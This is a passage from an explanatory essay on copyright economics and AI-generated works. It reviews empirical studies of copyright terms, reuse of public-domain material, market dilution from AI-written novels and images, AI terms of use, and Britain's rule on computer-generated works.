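Napoleon's conquests gave some Italian composers copyright and left others without it. Lombardy and Venetia came under French control early, and in 1801 their new republic adopted French copyright law. Composers got exclusive rights for life, and their heirs kept them for another ten years. The states that France took over after 1804 received the French civil code, which preserved existing copyright but did not introduce it elsewhere. Until the 1820s, composers in six other Italian states with the same language and culture as Lombardy and Venetia had no copyright.

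Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, compared the two groups of states before and after 1801. According to *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, their short account of the research, the number of new operas in Lombardy and Venetia rose by 157 per cent relative to the other states. Those are only two states, and they included Milan and Venice, major opera cities where output might have grown faster for other reasons. But the remaining states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840, and composers there became more productive too.

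Copyright also made the operas more popular and longer-lasting. Composers had earned money only when they delivered a work, but copyright let them charge theatres for every performance, so it paid to write operas that audiences would still want in twenty years. Gioachino Rossini, who thought the theatres of Naples paid too little, said he would give them pieces with "nothing new in them but the variations". Giorcelli and Moser found the improvement in notable performances at the time, in later performances at the Metropolitan Opera in New York, and in whether the operas were still on sale on Amazon in the 2010s.

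Yang and Zhang cite this study as evidence that copyright encourages creative work. It applies only partly to AI, because an opera took a composer a lot of time, whereas a generated picture costs a few cents and will appear with or without copyright. The increase in output is therefore better evidence about generated feature films than about generated pictures.

The change in quality may apply more widely, because it concerns what kind of work people choose to make. Suppose a producer can spend $20 on a generated song that earns $60 in a week and is then forgotten, or $500 on refining one that would earn $10 a week for two years. With copyright, the refined song makes a profit of $540 and the quick one $40. If free copies end the refined song's income after four weeks, it loses $460, so the producer makes the quick song instead.

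### Why longer protection added little

Italian states later lengthened their copyrights, but Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit from protection that outlasted the composer. The number of new operas even fell. The law of 1801 gave a new opera an expected copyright term of about 39 years, and few operas still had an audience after that.

Income in the distant future is worth little today. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an opera that earned $100 a year for 39 years would be worth about $1,700 at its premiere. Another 20 years at the same income would add about $190, or 11 per cent. In 1998 the United States extended protection for older works from 75 to 95 years. By the same arithmetic, that adds less than 2 per cent to a work's initial value. A longer term also makes younger composers wait longer before they can borrow from existing work without paying.

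The same calculation applies to AI output, so any argument for protecting an expensive AI-generated film supports only a short term of protection.

### What copyright does to book prices

Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, studied a British Act of 1814 that happened to lengthen some copyrights more than others. Before the Act, a book had 14 years of protection, plus another 14 if its author was still alive. The Act gave every book at least 28 years, so books by dead authors gained the most. Doubling the length of copyright was associated with a price rise of roughly 50 per cent. Publishers used the extra time to sell at a high price to eager buyers before lowering the price for everyone else. Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright’s Consequences?*, points out that the customers were mainly commercial lending libraries, so the figure may not apply to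 a modern bookshop.

Modern researchers use an accident of timing in American copyright law. The 1998 extension came just after books published in 1922 had entered the public domain and just before those from 1923 would have. For the next twenty years, anyone could reprint a bestseller from 1922, but one from 1923 still had an owner if somebody had renewed its copyright.

Heald (2008), in *Property Rights and the Efficient Exploitation of Copyrighted Works*, found no price difference between copyrighted and public-domain books among 287 old titles still in print. Among 40 titles that had remained popular, however, the copyrighted ones cost 41 to 81 per cent more. Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, compared bestsellers from 1910 to 1936 on Amazon and put the difference at about 27 per cent. Liebowitz found average list prices of $20.63 for copyrighted editions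 and $17.86 for public-domain ones. The gap of 16 per cent is close to the usual royalty, but it was larger for books that sold well.

A later comment on Reimers's article, also titled *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, reports that the price difference becomes small and statistically insignificant when the comparison leaves out used books. Together, the studies suggest that copyright adds little to the price of most old books but can add a lot to the price of the few that many people still want.

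### Baseball Digest on Wikipedia

In December 2008, Google Books put every past issue of the magazine *Baseball Digest* online for anyone to read. The magazine's publisher had never renewed the copyright in issues from before 1964, so those were in the public domain, while later issues were still protected. Nagaraj (2017), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, counted how often Wikipedia cited each year's issues. Wikipedia hardly cited any of them before 2008. The table shows how many citations a year's issues had, on average, in 2012.

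| Type of citation | Free issues (1944–1963) | Copyrighted issues (1964–1984) |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Text | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| All | 21.0 | 10.3 |

Copyright made almost no difference to text, because an editor can lawfully restate an article's facts in new words, which is not possible with a photograph. The 1963 issues gained about 51 citations between 2008 and 2012, while the 1964 issues, just across the legal boundary, gained only about 17. A gradual change in the magazine or in readers' interests would not produce such a sudden drop.

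After allowing for other differences between the issues, Nagaraj estimates that the free issues gained 5.6 more citations per year of publication, about 135 per cent of the average. An estimate based on proportional changes is about 32 per cent, which he recommends as the more conservative figure. Wikipedia pages about players from the copyrighted period also gained 20 per cent less traffic, and the effect was largest for less popular players.

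### German science books in wartime

Scientists also build on existing work, and copyright can make that work too expensive for them. During the Second World War, the US government gave American publishers temporary licences to reprint German-owned science books. The books were still under copyright, but the copyright owners could no longer keep the reprints out of American libraries. Biasi and Moser, in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that prices fell by 25 per cent.

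Biasi and Moser compared 334 German books reprinted under the licences with 1,683 Swiss books that the licences did not cover. According to the American Economic Association, the reprinted books received an extra 0.202 English-language citations a year, an increase of 67 per cent. Because publishers might have picked the best German books, which should attract more citations in every language, Biasi and Moser also compared citations by English-language authors with citations by other authors, and again found an increase.

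Cheaper books reached more American libraries, including those at less wealthy institutions, and Biasi and Moser found that citations increased most in the places that gained access. The number of new PhDs also grew more in areas near libraries that had the books. The benefit was especially strong in mathematics, which depends more on books and people than on laboratories.

### Landes and Posner's case for renewable copyright

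If unowned works are cheaper and people reuse them more, protection should arguably end as soon as it has served its purpose of encouraging creation. In *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright* (2003), the economist William Landes and the judge Richard Posner questioned that conclusion, challenging the widely accepted view that economic efficiency requires copyright to expire.

One argument for copyright is that a work needs investment after its creation as well as before. Somebody has to get a book into shops and onto reading lists, and will do so only if they profit from the resulting sales. Suppose a publisher can spend $10,000 promoting an old novel and sell 5,000 more copies at a profit of $3 each. If the publisher owns the copyright, it makes $15,000 and comes out $5,000 ahead. If four publishers sell the novel and share the extra sales equally, the one that paid for the promotion receives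 $3,750 and loses $6,250, so none of them promotes the book.

Under their proposal, the owner of a copyright could keep renewing it for as long as the work was worth renewing, and works that were not renewed would enter the public domain. *Have We Misunderstood Copyright?*, the journal version of Liebowitz's paper, also favours exploring renewal, because owners would then decide which works need longer protection. Orphan works, whose owners nobody can trace, would become free to use because no one would renew them.

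Sellers sometimes promote products that their rivals also sell. Supermarkets advertise milk, and a publisher of Jane Austen can attract buyers with a better introduction or cover. The argument that books out of copyright suffer from neglect assumes sellers won't do this, so it needs to be tested against evidence.

### Are free books neglected?

Heald found that copyrighted bestsellers were no more likely than public-domain ones to be in print. Fortune's *Copyright actually keeps many books off the market, study says* (2013) reports that he later found far more books from the 1850s than from the 1950s sold new on Amazon, even though publishers released many more titles in the 1950s. According to the American Economic Association's *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019), Reimers found that copyrighted bestsellers had 26 fewer editions in 2013 than similar public-domain ones. The gap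 was widest for the best books, judged by library loans and literary recognition.

Buccafusco and Heald (2012), in *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?*, tested the same claim with audiobooks, which require new investment because somebody has to pay a narrator. They compared public domain bestsellers from 1913 to 1922 with copyrighted bestsellers from 1923 to 1932. Publishers were significantly more likely to have recorded the public domain books.

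Liebowitz objects that a listed edition may never sell. A print-on-demand company prints a book only after somebody orders it, so it can advertise hundreds of thousands of old titles at almost no cost. Of 774 listed editions of former bestsellers in his data, 480 sold no copies in 2004, and 311 sold none in 13 years. In the BookScan sales figures he used, the average copyrighted title sold 8,799 copies in 2004 and the average public-domain title sold 2,320. The median copyrighted title sold 178 copies, and the median public-domain title sold fewer than eight.

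These sales figures support Landes and Posner, but the copyrighted books were also newer. Nearly all of them dated from 1923 to 1950, while the public domain books were mostly from 1895 to 1922. Liebowitz acknowledges that readers may prefer newer books for other reasons, such as changes in language and morals. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *What happens when books enter the public domain* (2019) points out a related limit of Heald's studies, which covered only the United States and so had to compare similar books under different rules. Comparing the same book in two countries, one where it is protected and one where it is in the public domain, would avoid this problem.

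Researchers also dispute whether copyright on old books benefits society. Reimers calculated that the 1998 extension cost readers significantly more than it earned copyright owners, and that shortening the term by a year would benefit readers by a couple of million dollars a year, mostly from orphan works. For blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*, however, owners gained more from copyright than readers lost. The comment on her article argues that she undercounted sales of the most popular titles and overstated free downloads. With corrected data, her own model shows copyright increasing welfare.

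Both sides may be right, because they are measuring different things. Competing publishers keep public-domain bestsellers available in many cheap editions, while a single owner may sell more copies by promoting one edition.

### Overuse and poor copies

People who want longer copyrights worry that free works will be overused or misused as well as neglected. OpenGLAM's *Do bad things happen when works enter the Public Domain?* describes their claims that a work will lose its appeal if too many people use it, and that poor copies or unpleasant associations will damage it.

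Buccafusco and Heald found that audiobooks of public-domain novels were as well made as those of copyrighted ones. A poor recording did seem to lower listeners' opinion of the book, but public-domain books were no more likely to have one.

Evidence from audiobooks cannot settle the claim about overuse, because people choose whether to listen to them. Listeners might tire of a song that plays in every shop and advertisement. Buccafusco and Heald reply that businesses would avoid annoying their customers with it. Written Description (2012), a law blog, finds this plausible but notes that it does not follow from their experiment. An unowned AI-generated cartoon character is more like the song than an audiobook, since anyone could put it in an advertisement, where people would see it without choosing to.

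### How AI output differs from an old bestseller

The studies of reprints and audiobooks cover only works that already exist. As Liebowitz notes, authors writing in the 1920s probably expected their copyrights to expire long before the twenty-first century, so the law that applied to their books in 2004 cannot have affected how hard they worked. Those authors also had years of protected income first. An AI-generated film would be free to copy from its first day, and its producers would know this before spending any money. The reuse studies therefore measure what the public gains from free copying once a work exists, but not whether anybody would make the film.

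Researchers also mostly studied former bestsellers, whose titles some readers already knew, and even so half the public-domain ones in Liebowitz's data sold seven copies or fewer in 2004. A newly generated novel has no reputation, and it competes with a growing number of similar novels. Competing publishers reprint Austen because they know that people want to read her, but they don't know whether anybody wants the generated novel. A publisher has to spend money to find out, and if the novel succeeds, rivals can sell the same text. Landes and Posner's argument is therefore stronger for an unknown AI work worth promoting than for the classics. Most AI output is not worth promoting, and few owners would bother to renew a copyright in it.

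### Knowing that a work is free

Wikipedia's editors were slow to use the free issues of *Baseball Digest*. An issue from December 1963 lost its copyright in 1991 and went online in 2008, but the gain from its free status became clear only around 2011. By then, some of Wikipedia's most active editors had learned that the old issues were free. One told Nagaraj that he had noticed another editor using a free photograph of the player Brooks Robinson and realised there would be more.

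Those editors were free to reuse any photograph from an issue published before 1964, so one discovery gave them twenty years of the magazine's photographs. The date of an AI-generated picture doesn't show whether it is free to reuse, and its producer may be hiding the AI's role.

Uncertainty about ownership can by itself stop people from using a free work. Suppose a picture is worth $20 to a small business, which thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the picture has an owner who will demand $500. The expected cost is $25, so the business does not use the picture, even if it is free. A reliable mark showing that the picture is unowned would change that decision. The gains that Nagaraj measured should therefore carry over to AI output that people can identify as unowned, but much less to other unowned output.

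### When a user could generate a substitute

Free copying is also worth less when people can easily make something similar. In the earlier example, half of the 10,000 readers paid $10 for a repair manual and the other half went without. If anyone could copy the manual for 10 cents, readers would gain $69,000 in total. Of that, $49,500 would come out of the owner's earnings and only $19,500 would be new value.

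If each reader could generate an equally good manual for $3 in fees and time, the owner could not charge more than $3, and at that price everyone would buy. Free copying would then save readers $29,000, but the owner would lose the same amount, so society would gain nothing. Copying is still useful if every reader would otherwise generate a separate manual, which would cost $30,000 in total, compared with $1,003 to generate one and copy it 10,000 times.

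The photographs in *Baseball Digest* had no such substitute. An encyclopedia needs a record of what Brooks Robinson looked like, which an image generator cannot provide. A scientist in the 1940s could not have produced a German textbook on demand either. Much AI output is easier to replace, particularly decorative pictures and background music, so the losses to readers and editors in the older studies probably overstate what the public would lose if such material were copyrighted.

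Some AI output, such as a tested recipe for a new battery material, is expensive to replace because its value comes from the testing. Free copying of the recipe could help poorer laboratories, as cheap American reprints of German books helped poorer universities during the war. But publishers could reprint those books only because they had already been published, whereas a company that cannot own a tested recipe has a reason to keep it secret.

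## Crowding, upkeep and private control of unowned output

When anyone can generate a substitute for an unowned picture or novel, a free copy of it is worth less. The substitutes also compete with one another for limited space on a shop's front page and for readers' limited time. Scholars of the commons have long studied why people overuse shared resources and how some groups avoid this.

### Overuse and the rules that prevent it

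In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it, a problem he called the tragedy of the commons. Suppose ten households each graze five cows on a village pasture, and each cow gives $100 worth of milk a year. If one household adds a sixth cow, the grass gets thinner and every cow gives only $97 worth. That household's income rises from $500 to $582, while the other nine lose $135 between them. The village is $53 worse off, but every household has the same reason to add a cow. Hardin thought only government control or private ownership could stop this.

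Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, point out that Hardin assumed his pasture was "open to all". Many real pastures, forests and fisheries belong to a defined group that can keep others out. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, won a Nobel Prize in economics after showing how such groups govern themselves. These groups tend to decide who may use the resource and how much each member may take. They also watch for cheating and punish it lightly at first and more heavily if it continues. According to Rose (2011), in *Ostrom and the lawyers*, American legal scholars have drawn on Ostrom's examples to argue that people can manage resources through informal norms, without individual ownership or government coercion.

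Hardin's argument still applies to resources that nobody governs, such as ocean fisheries that have collapsed. But government control can make matters worse. When some developing countries nationalised their forests, villagers' own rules lost legal force. The governments often lacked the staff to enforce new ones, so the forests became open to everybody.

The groups in Ostrom's best-known book shared small resources that had clear boundaries and mattered a great deal to their users. An online bookshop with sellers all over the world has few of these advantages. Competition law may also prevent sellers from limiting their own output. Hess and Ostrom describe how the Justice Department prosecuted American fishing unions under antitrust law for trying to restrict entry and catches in the 1950s. Romance novelists who agreed to publish no more than two books a year each might face the same charge.

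### What AI output can use up

Images are nonrival, so copying one does not use it up. *Fencing off ideas* (Boyle, 2002) makes the same point about texts, music files and gene sequences. However, AI output can strain other shared resources.

| Shared resource | What reduces it | Who could set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' attention | Each new title that competes for it | Shops, through search results and recommendations |
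| Prominent places in a catalogue | Each title that takes one | Shops |
| Reviewers' time | Each submission that somebody has to check | Platforms, publishers and government offices |
| New human work for training | Lower incomes for the people who make it, and their decisions to withhold it | AI companies, through payment and consent |

Training an AI system on a painting does not use up the painting, but the artist may respond by not making or not showing the next one.

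Some shared resources become more valuable as more people use them, an effect the legal scholar Carol Rose called the "comedy of the commons". Benkler explains in *Commons Unmodified* that Rose studied the public's rights in roads, waterways and public squares. A market square attracts more sellers when it attracts more buyers. Similarly, if a thousand apps use one AI-generated symbol for "save", people have to learn it only once. An owner who charged for the symbol would push some of those apps to invent another.

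*Romans, Roads, and Romantic Creators* (Rose, 2003) considers the two main arguments for exclusive rights, that people will overuse shared resources and that nobody will invest in them. Only the second is a strong argument against letting people copy AI output, and only when the work is expensive to make.

The legal scholar Michael Heller described the opposite of Hardin's problem. In an anticommons, many people each own a piece of something and can block its use, so people use it too little. Suppose a documentary maker wants 200 AI-generated background pictures, each with a different owner. If there is a 2 per cent chance that any one owner refuses or cannot be found, the chance of getting permission for all 200 is less than 2 per cent. The documentary maker could generate replacements, so this problem is milder for interchangeable images than for patents on a gene that has no substitute.

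### How cheap novels dilute income

Suppose readers of one kind of novel spend $1 million a year, divided equally among the titles on sale, and each novel takes $5,000 worth of a writer's time. Writers will keep adding novels until there are 200, each earning $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the number of titles can rise to 10,000, each earning $100. Anyone who still spends $5,000 on a novel needs it to sell fifty times as well as the average one to break even.

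This fall in income per title is called dilution. Each new seller, like the household with the sixth cow, ignores the income that others lose. The extra cow reduced the village's total milk, but an extra novel may give readers a better choice, so readers can gain from crowding even when writers lose.

### The study of 14,419 novels

The most detailed evidence of dilution comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had hardly sold. A large publisher supplied daily sales figures through June 2026, which gave usable data on 14,419 titles.

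The researchers ran the full text of each book, chapter by chapter, through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram divides a text into short passages and labels each one. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram labelled more than 25 per cent of its passages as something other than human-written. In tests, this version of Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 per cent of human texts and missed 0.14 per cent of AI texts.

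The table shows each group's share of the market, with sales and revenue counted from pre-orders until 90 days after release.

| AI text detected | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A book with substantial AI text therefore earned about half as much, on average, as one with none. Such books made up only 10 per cent of the best-selling twentieth of titles, but the most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, before Amazon's commission. Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost none of the copies sold in the sample in early 2023 but about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

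Some sellers relied on volume. One author, known as Coral Hart, reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 each. But most authors who tried AI did not publish more often. Of the 824 author names the researchers followed after a first book with substantial AI text, 311 did.

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of titles selling at least one copy in a quarter rose 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue rose only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by more than half. These figures overstate the effect of crowding because the sample contains no books from before 2023, so its catalogue starts small and gets older. For example, a shop might open with 100 new titles and add 100 each quarter. If every title sells ten copies in its first quarter and two in each later one, in the 13th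 quarter the shop has 13 times as many titles as in the first but only 3.4 times the sales, even though no book has taken a sale from another.

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing what books earned in the same period around their release. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the whole decline cannot be explained by poorly selling AI books lowering the average. In fantasy, horror and supernatural fiction, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, books with no detected AI text earned 35 per cent more.

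This pattern fits dilution but does not prove it. The researchers could not assign AI books to some genres and keep them out of others, and they describe their comparisons as observational. A fashion for fantasy and horror could produce the same result. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading, and then fell in 2025. Some books with no detected AI text may be AI work that escaped detection, perhaps because the seller had specially trained the system. Their lower earnings would make human writers' losses look larger than they were.

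The study also does not measure how much of this fiction is unowned, and some novelists may have rewritten enough of an AI draft to own much of the book. It covers only the producers' side of the market, so Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may have gained from lower prices and more variety.

### An image marketplace where buyers gained

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) has a better comparison. It studies a large stock image platform that began accepting AI images in December 2022, provided that sellers labelled them. For legal reasons, the platform kept AI images out of some markets, such as pictures containing brand names. The paper compares markets that allowed AI images with markets that did not, before and after the change.

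Where the platform allowed AI, the number of new images rose by 78 per cent, or about 4,900 a month, even though sellers added about 800 fewer images made without AI. Sales rose by 39 per cent. Because the supply of images grew faster than sales, any one image became less likely to sell. The number of active sellers rose by 88 per cent overall, while the number who did not use AI fell by 23 per cent.

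Buyers gained from the change. Prices did not change, because the platform charges the same for every image, but the images on offer became 28 to 35 per cent more varied. The estimated quality of new images rose by about 2 per cent, partly because the sellers who stayed without using AI made better ones. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar. But in small specialist markets, production switched almost entirely to AI.

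The estimates may be somewhat too large, since artists sell in several markets. A photographer who left a crowded market for one without AI images would lower the count in one group and raise it in the other. The platform also had advantages over Amazon's bookshop, because it required AI labels and its staff checked every submission. Those staff presumably had far more images to check.

### Artists who show less work

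Artists can also hold back work because they object to AI companies using it. In November 2022 the art site DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and made its members' pictures available for AI training by default. It reversed the default within two days, after protests. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied members of the site who did not use AI, comparing 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts, whose work an image generator threatens less.

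After the launch, the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than expected from the craft artists' output. A second statistical method estimated a fall of 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Lin also followed 1,467 artists who posted on Instagram as well. The digital artists in this group posted less on DeviantArt but about as much as before on Instagram, and the quality of what they shared did not change. They were apparently making as much art as before but posting less of it on the site that had offered it for training.

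If the three other image generators that became available in the months before DreamUp had taken customers from digital artists, those artists would probably have posted less on Instagram too. Lin also cites a study of another site, LOFTER, where artists published 40 to 50 per cent less after the site introduced an image generator and continued to publish less after it removed the tool.

Owning AI output would not bring this work back, because the artists were worried about AI companies using their pictures. Payment or a reliable way to refuse training would address that worry more directly. The AI books also draw heavily on existing writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five other books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. These phrases made up 41.6 per cent of the text in best-selling books with substantial AI text,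 compared with 37.2 per cent in bestsellers without AI and 19.1 per cent in award-winning novels. The measure shows overlap with earlier books but does not show that text was copied from any particular one.

### Would ownership reduce the crowding?

The owner of a pasture can limit the herd because they control all the grass. Copyright in a generated novel would give its owner control over that text but not over the readers who might buy it, so anyone else could still publish a similar novel.

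Ownership could even add to the crowding. Suppose copyists take a fifth of the $1 million that readers spend in the earlier example. Producers of generated novels then share $800,000 and produce 8,000 titles. If they owned their novels and could keep the whole $1 million, they would produce 10,000.

Ownership would also remove some clutter, because owners could take down copies that others had listed under new titles and covers. How much this would help depends on how often people would copy a novel when they could generate a new one for only $100. They would mostly copy books that were already selling well.

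Ownership might also lead producers to make fewer and better works, as it did for Italian opera composers, who began to write operas that would last. Those composers had to write fewer operas to spend more time on each, whereas someone using AI can refine one novel while the system generates a hundred others.

Pluralistic's *Everything Made By an AI Is In the Public Domain*, a blog post from the week after Stephen Thaler lost in the district court, argues that denying copyright protects creative workers because studios will keep paying people rather than give up copyright. That prediction is plausible for a film studio that earns money from licences, but a studio can also add a token human step and keep the copyright. The prediction applies even less to a seller who publishes generated romances under 21 names without disclosing the use of AI.

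None of the books that Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled disclosed AI use, so rivals had little way of knowing which text they could lawfully copy. This gave sellers much of the protection that ownership would have given them. The study therefore cannot show how crowded the market would be if everyone knew which novels were free to copy.

Limiting entry would reduce crowding more directly. If the bookshop in the example charged $400 to list a title, a generated novel would cost $500 to produce and list instead of $100, and the number of titles would fall from 10,000 to 2,000. The fee would add only 8 per cent to the cost of a novel that took $5,000 worth of a writer's time. But a shop that earns a commission has little reason to charge such a fee while total sales are rising, as they did on the image marketplace. Ostrom's groups had a stronger motive for restraint because the people who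 made the rules lost out when the resource declined.

### Control through terms of use

AI companies try to control what customers do with output that nobody owns. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the legal protection for this control is weak. They collected terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Midjourney and other developers that, with varying wording, forbade customers from using the service or its output to build competing systems. Some companies disclaimed ownership of the output or assigned their rights to the user, but still restricted its use.

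If nobody has copyright in the output, customers need no licence to copy it, so a company can rely only on their promise not to. Some American courts will not enforce such a promise, because federal copyright law overrides state contract law when a contract would recreate copyright protection. Courts in other parts of the country are more willing to enforce it.

The promise also does not bind a rival who trains a system on answers that customers have posted online. A court might refuse to enforce a ban on competition even against the customer, on antitrust or other public policy grounds.

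When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms, although some had suspended accounts. Suspension can be a serious threat to a business that depends on a system every day, but it matters much less to somebody who has already collected the answers they wanted.

Henderson and Lemley are glad that companies may be unable to create their own substitute for copyright, since terms like these discourage research and competition. But terms that forbid harmful uses, such as making sexual images of people without their consent, have the same weakness, so Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit those uses directly.

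### Fences without ownership

A company that controls access to its output may not need enforceable terms. The image marketplace sells subscriptions to labelled AI pictures, many of which probably have no owner. Buyers pay for search tools and for the staff who remove bad images. Non-subscribers may copy an unowned picture once a buyer has published it, but the marketplace still controls access to the whole collection.

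Libraries used to buy printed academic journals, which they could keep and lend. Hess and Ostrom describe how publishers moved to licensing electronic journals instead, so that they could withdraw titles or limit how often people read them. A group of libraries responded with LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system that lets each library keep its own copies of what it has subscribed to. A collection of unowned AI pictures on one company's servers could also disappear if the company closed it.

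Boyle compares such restrictions with the enclosure of English common land, which landowners fenced off between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many economic historians believe that enclosure increased food production, because owners could invest in drainage and prevent overgrazing. Critics answer that it drove many of the rural poor off the land. Boyle described a second enclosure, in which governments extended exclusive rights to gene sequences, business methods and the like. He doubted that it would bring the same gains, because using an idea does not deplete it. New works also use pieces of older ones, so each new exclusive right makes later works more expensive to produce.

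American law has refused to grant copyright in autonomous output, and companies instead restrict access to it with passwords, contracts and secrecy. This protection can outlast copyright, which eventually expires, but a single leak can end it.

### A public domain that nobody can identify

Sellers who conceal the AI's role also leave the public unsure which works are free to reuse, and that doubt alone can deter reuse. Detection software does not remove the doubt, because it can flag passages in a novel that may be AI-generated but cannot show whether the novelist rewrote them or arranged them creatively enough to own the arrangement.

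An honest label therefore benefits the public as well as buyers. In the worked example, a creator with a skill of 0.7 loses $210 by disclosing that a picture is AI-made. If twenty other people would each gain $15 by reusing it, the label is worth $300 to them. They have no arrangement for paying the creator, so the creator leaves the picture unlabelled. This is the reverse of Hardin's pasture, where one household kept the gain and the others bore the loss.

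False labels can also present copyrighted work as unowned. Somebody could upload a photographer's work to a free collection and describe it as AI-generated, and anyone who copied it in reliance on the label would infringe the photographer's copyright. A few such cases might make users distrust the whole collection.

### Who could keep a shared stock

Hess and Ostrom separate the ideas in a work from the copy that contains them and from the facility, such as a library or an online archive, that stores the copies. Using an idea doesn't wear it out, but a facility decays without money and attention. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, an essay published by The Wealth of the Commons, treats a commons as a system of governance, not a place or a thing. By that definition, unowned images scattered around the web are not yet a commons.

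An archive of AI output would have to limit what people add, rather than what they take as villages do with a shared pasture, because downloading files doesn't use them up but too many uploads can make them hard to find. Storing ten million pictures is cheap, but checking the origin of each for one minute would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. Like the groups Ostrom studied, the archive could decide who may contribute, check a sample of their uploads and suspend people who repeatedly label them falsely.

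Open archives have managed with lighter checks. Hess and Ostrom cite arXiv, a free archive of mainly physics and mathematics papers, which had received 209,565 submissions by September 2002. It did not referee them, so readers had to judge their quality. Physicists can do that with physics papers, but a person looking at a picture usually cannot tell whether it has an owner.

Free software provides another model in the General Public License, which Boyle describes. It is a copyleft licence like the one on the original chardet. Such licences depend on copyright, so the keepers of an unowned collection could not use one to make strangers share their improvements.

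Boyle also explains how volunteers could do much of the work. People contribute to free software for many reasons, and a large project can succeed if it divides into small tasks and coordination takes little effort. Checking pictures divides easily, since one volunteer can check each picture. But AI systems can produce pictures faster than volunteers can check them, so an archive that accepted everything would soon fall behind.

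AI companies could supply the best evidence of origin, because their systems can record the prompt and the output when somebody makes a picture. But they may not want to run the archive themselves, since customers may want their prompts kept private. A library could run it instead, accepting only pictures that their makers chose to release and that came with a record from the AI company. Makers would also have to give up any rights in their pictures, because a person may have added protected material before or after generating the picture, and the record would not settle every claim.

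## How other ownership rules would change the incentives

American law leaves work made autonomously by AI unowned, but some countries give it an owner, and legal scholars have proposed other rules. Each rule changes how much a producer gains by hiding the AI's role or adding a human contributor, and how much users will pay for a better AI system.

The alternatives below cover text, images, music and code, but not inventions such as drugs.

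### Copyright for whoever arranged the work

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author when a work has no human author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the work's creation. With a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be whoever typed the prompt, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar provisions.

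Lord Young, the minister responsible for the 1988 Act, told Parliament that it would let people invest in AI systems "with confidence". The government also had in mind weather maps and statistical data, whose copyright protection was unclear at the time.

A rule like this removes the copyright reason for hiding AI use. In the licensing example, the creator's gain from hiding it falls from $252 to $84, and the remaining $84 comes entirely from buyers' dislike of AI work. A token human edit also becomes pointless, except for sales in countries such as the United States that still require a human author.

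The rule would also encourage some investment. In the earlier example, it would restore the $27 million a year that a developer lost when its customers could not own their pictures.

The main objection to granting copyright in autonomous AI outputs is that it would cost almost nothing to acquire. Suppose a company generates ten million pictures at five cents each, posts them online and demands $500 from anyone whose picture looks similar. If one picture in 5,000 leads to a payment, the company collects $1 million after spending $500,000. An illustrator who drew a similar picture without seeing the company's has not infringed its copyright, but may find it cheaper to pay than to prove this. Under the American rule, which leaves such pictures unowned, the company would have to falsely claim copyright to make the same demands.

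Protecting AI output would also make working by hand less attractive. In the worked example, nobody works by hand if AI work earns the same protected income as human work, even when buyers pay 20 per cent less for AI work.

### How much use the British rule has had

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Originality and GUIs* (2023) describes section 9(3) as unusual internationally and rarely litigated. The best-known ruling is the High Court's *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006), about coin-operated pool games. According to CMS's *Computer software copyright*, the software in Nova's game made some composite frames from the frames before and after them. The judge held that these were computer-generated works whose author was the person who had made the arrangements, such as Nova's designer.

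Nova's designers had programmed the frames that the software combined, so the case gives little guidance on a picture whose content no person decided. Such a picture may not qualify for British copyright, which covers only original works. Courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, bearing that person's "personal touch", but section 9(3) applies only when there is no human author. The UK Government thinks a court would probably find some way to give the section effect, because Parliament clearly meant it to have one, but no case has settled how.

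That doubt restores part of the incentive to hide AI use, because a producer who claims to have made the picture personally has a more secure copyright than one who admits that a machine made it. If the producer with a skill of 0.7 sees a one-in-three chance that a court would reject a section 9(3) claim, hiding the AI is still worth $70.

The government asked the public in December 2024 whether to keep, clarify or remove the protection. It received 11,520 responses, but fewer than half answered the questions about computer-generated works. Of those who answered in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the protection. Many were artists and writers who feared competition from AI, so the figure is a poor guide to the rule's economic value. OpenAI said that removal would not affect it because it does not claim copyright in its systems' output.

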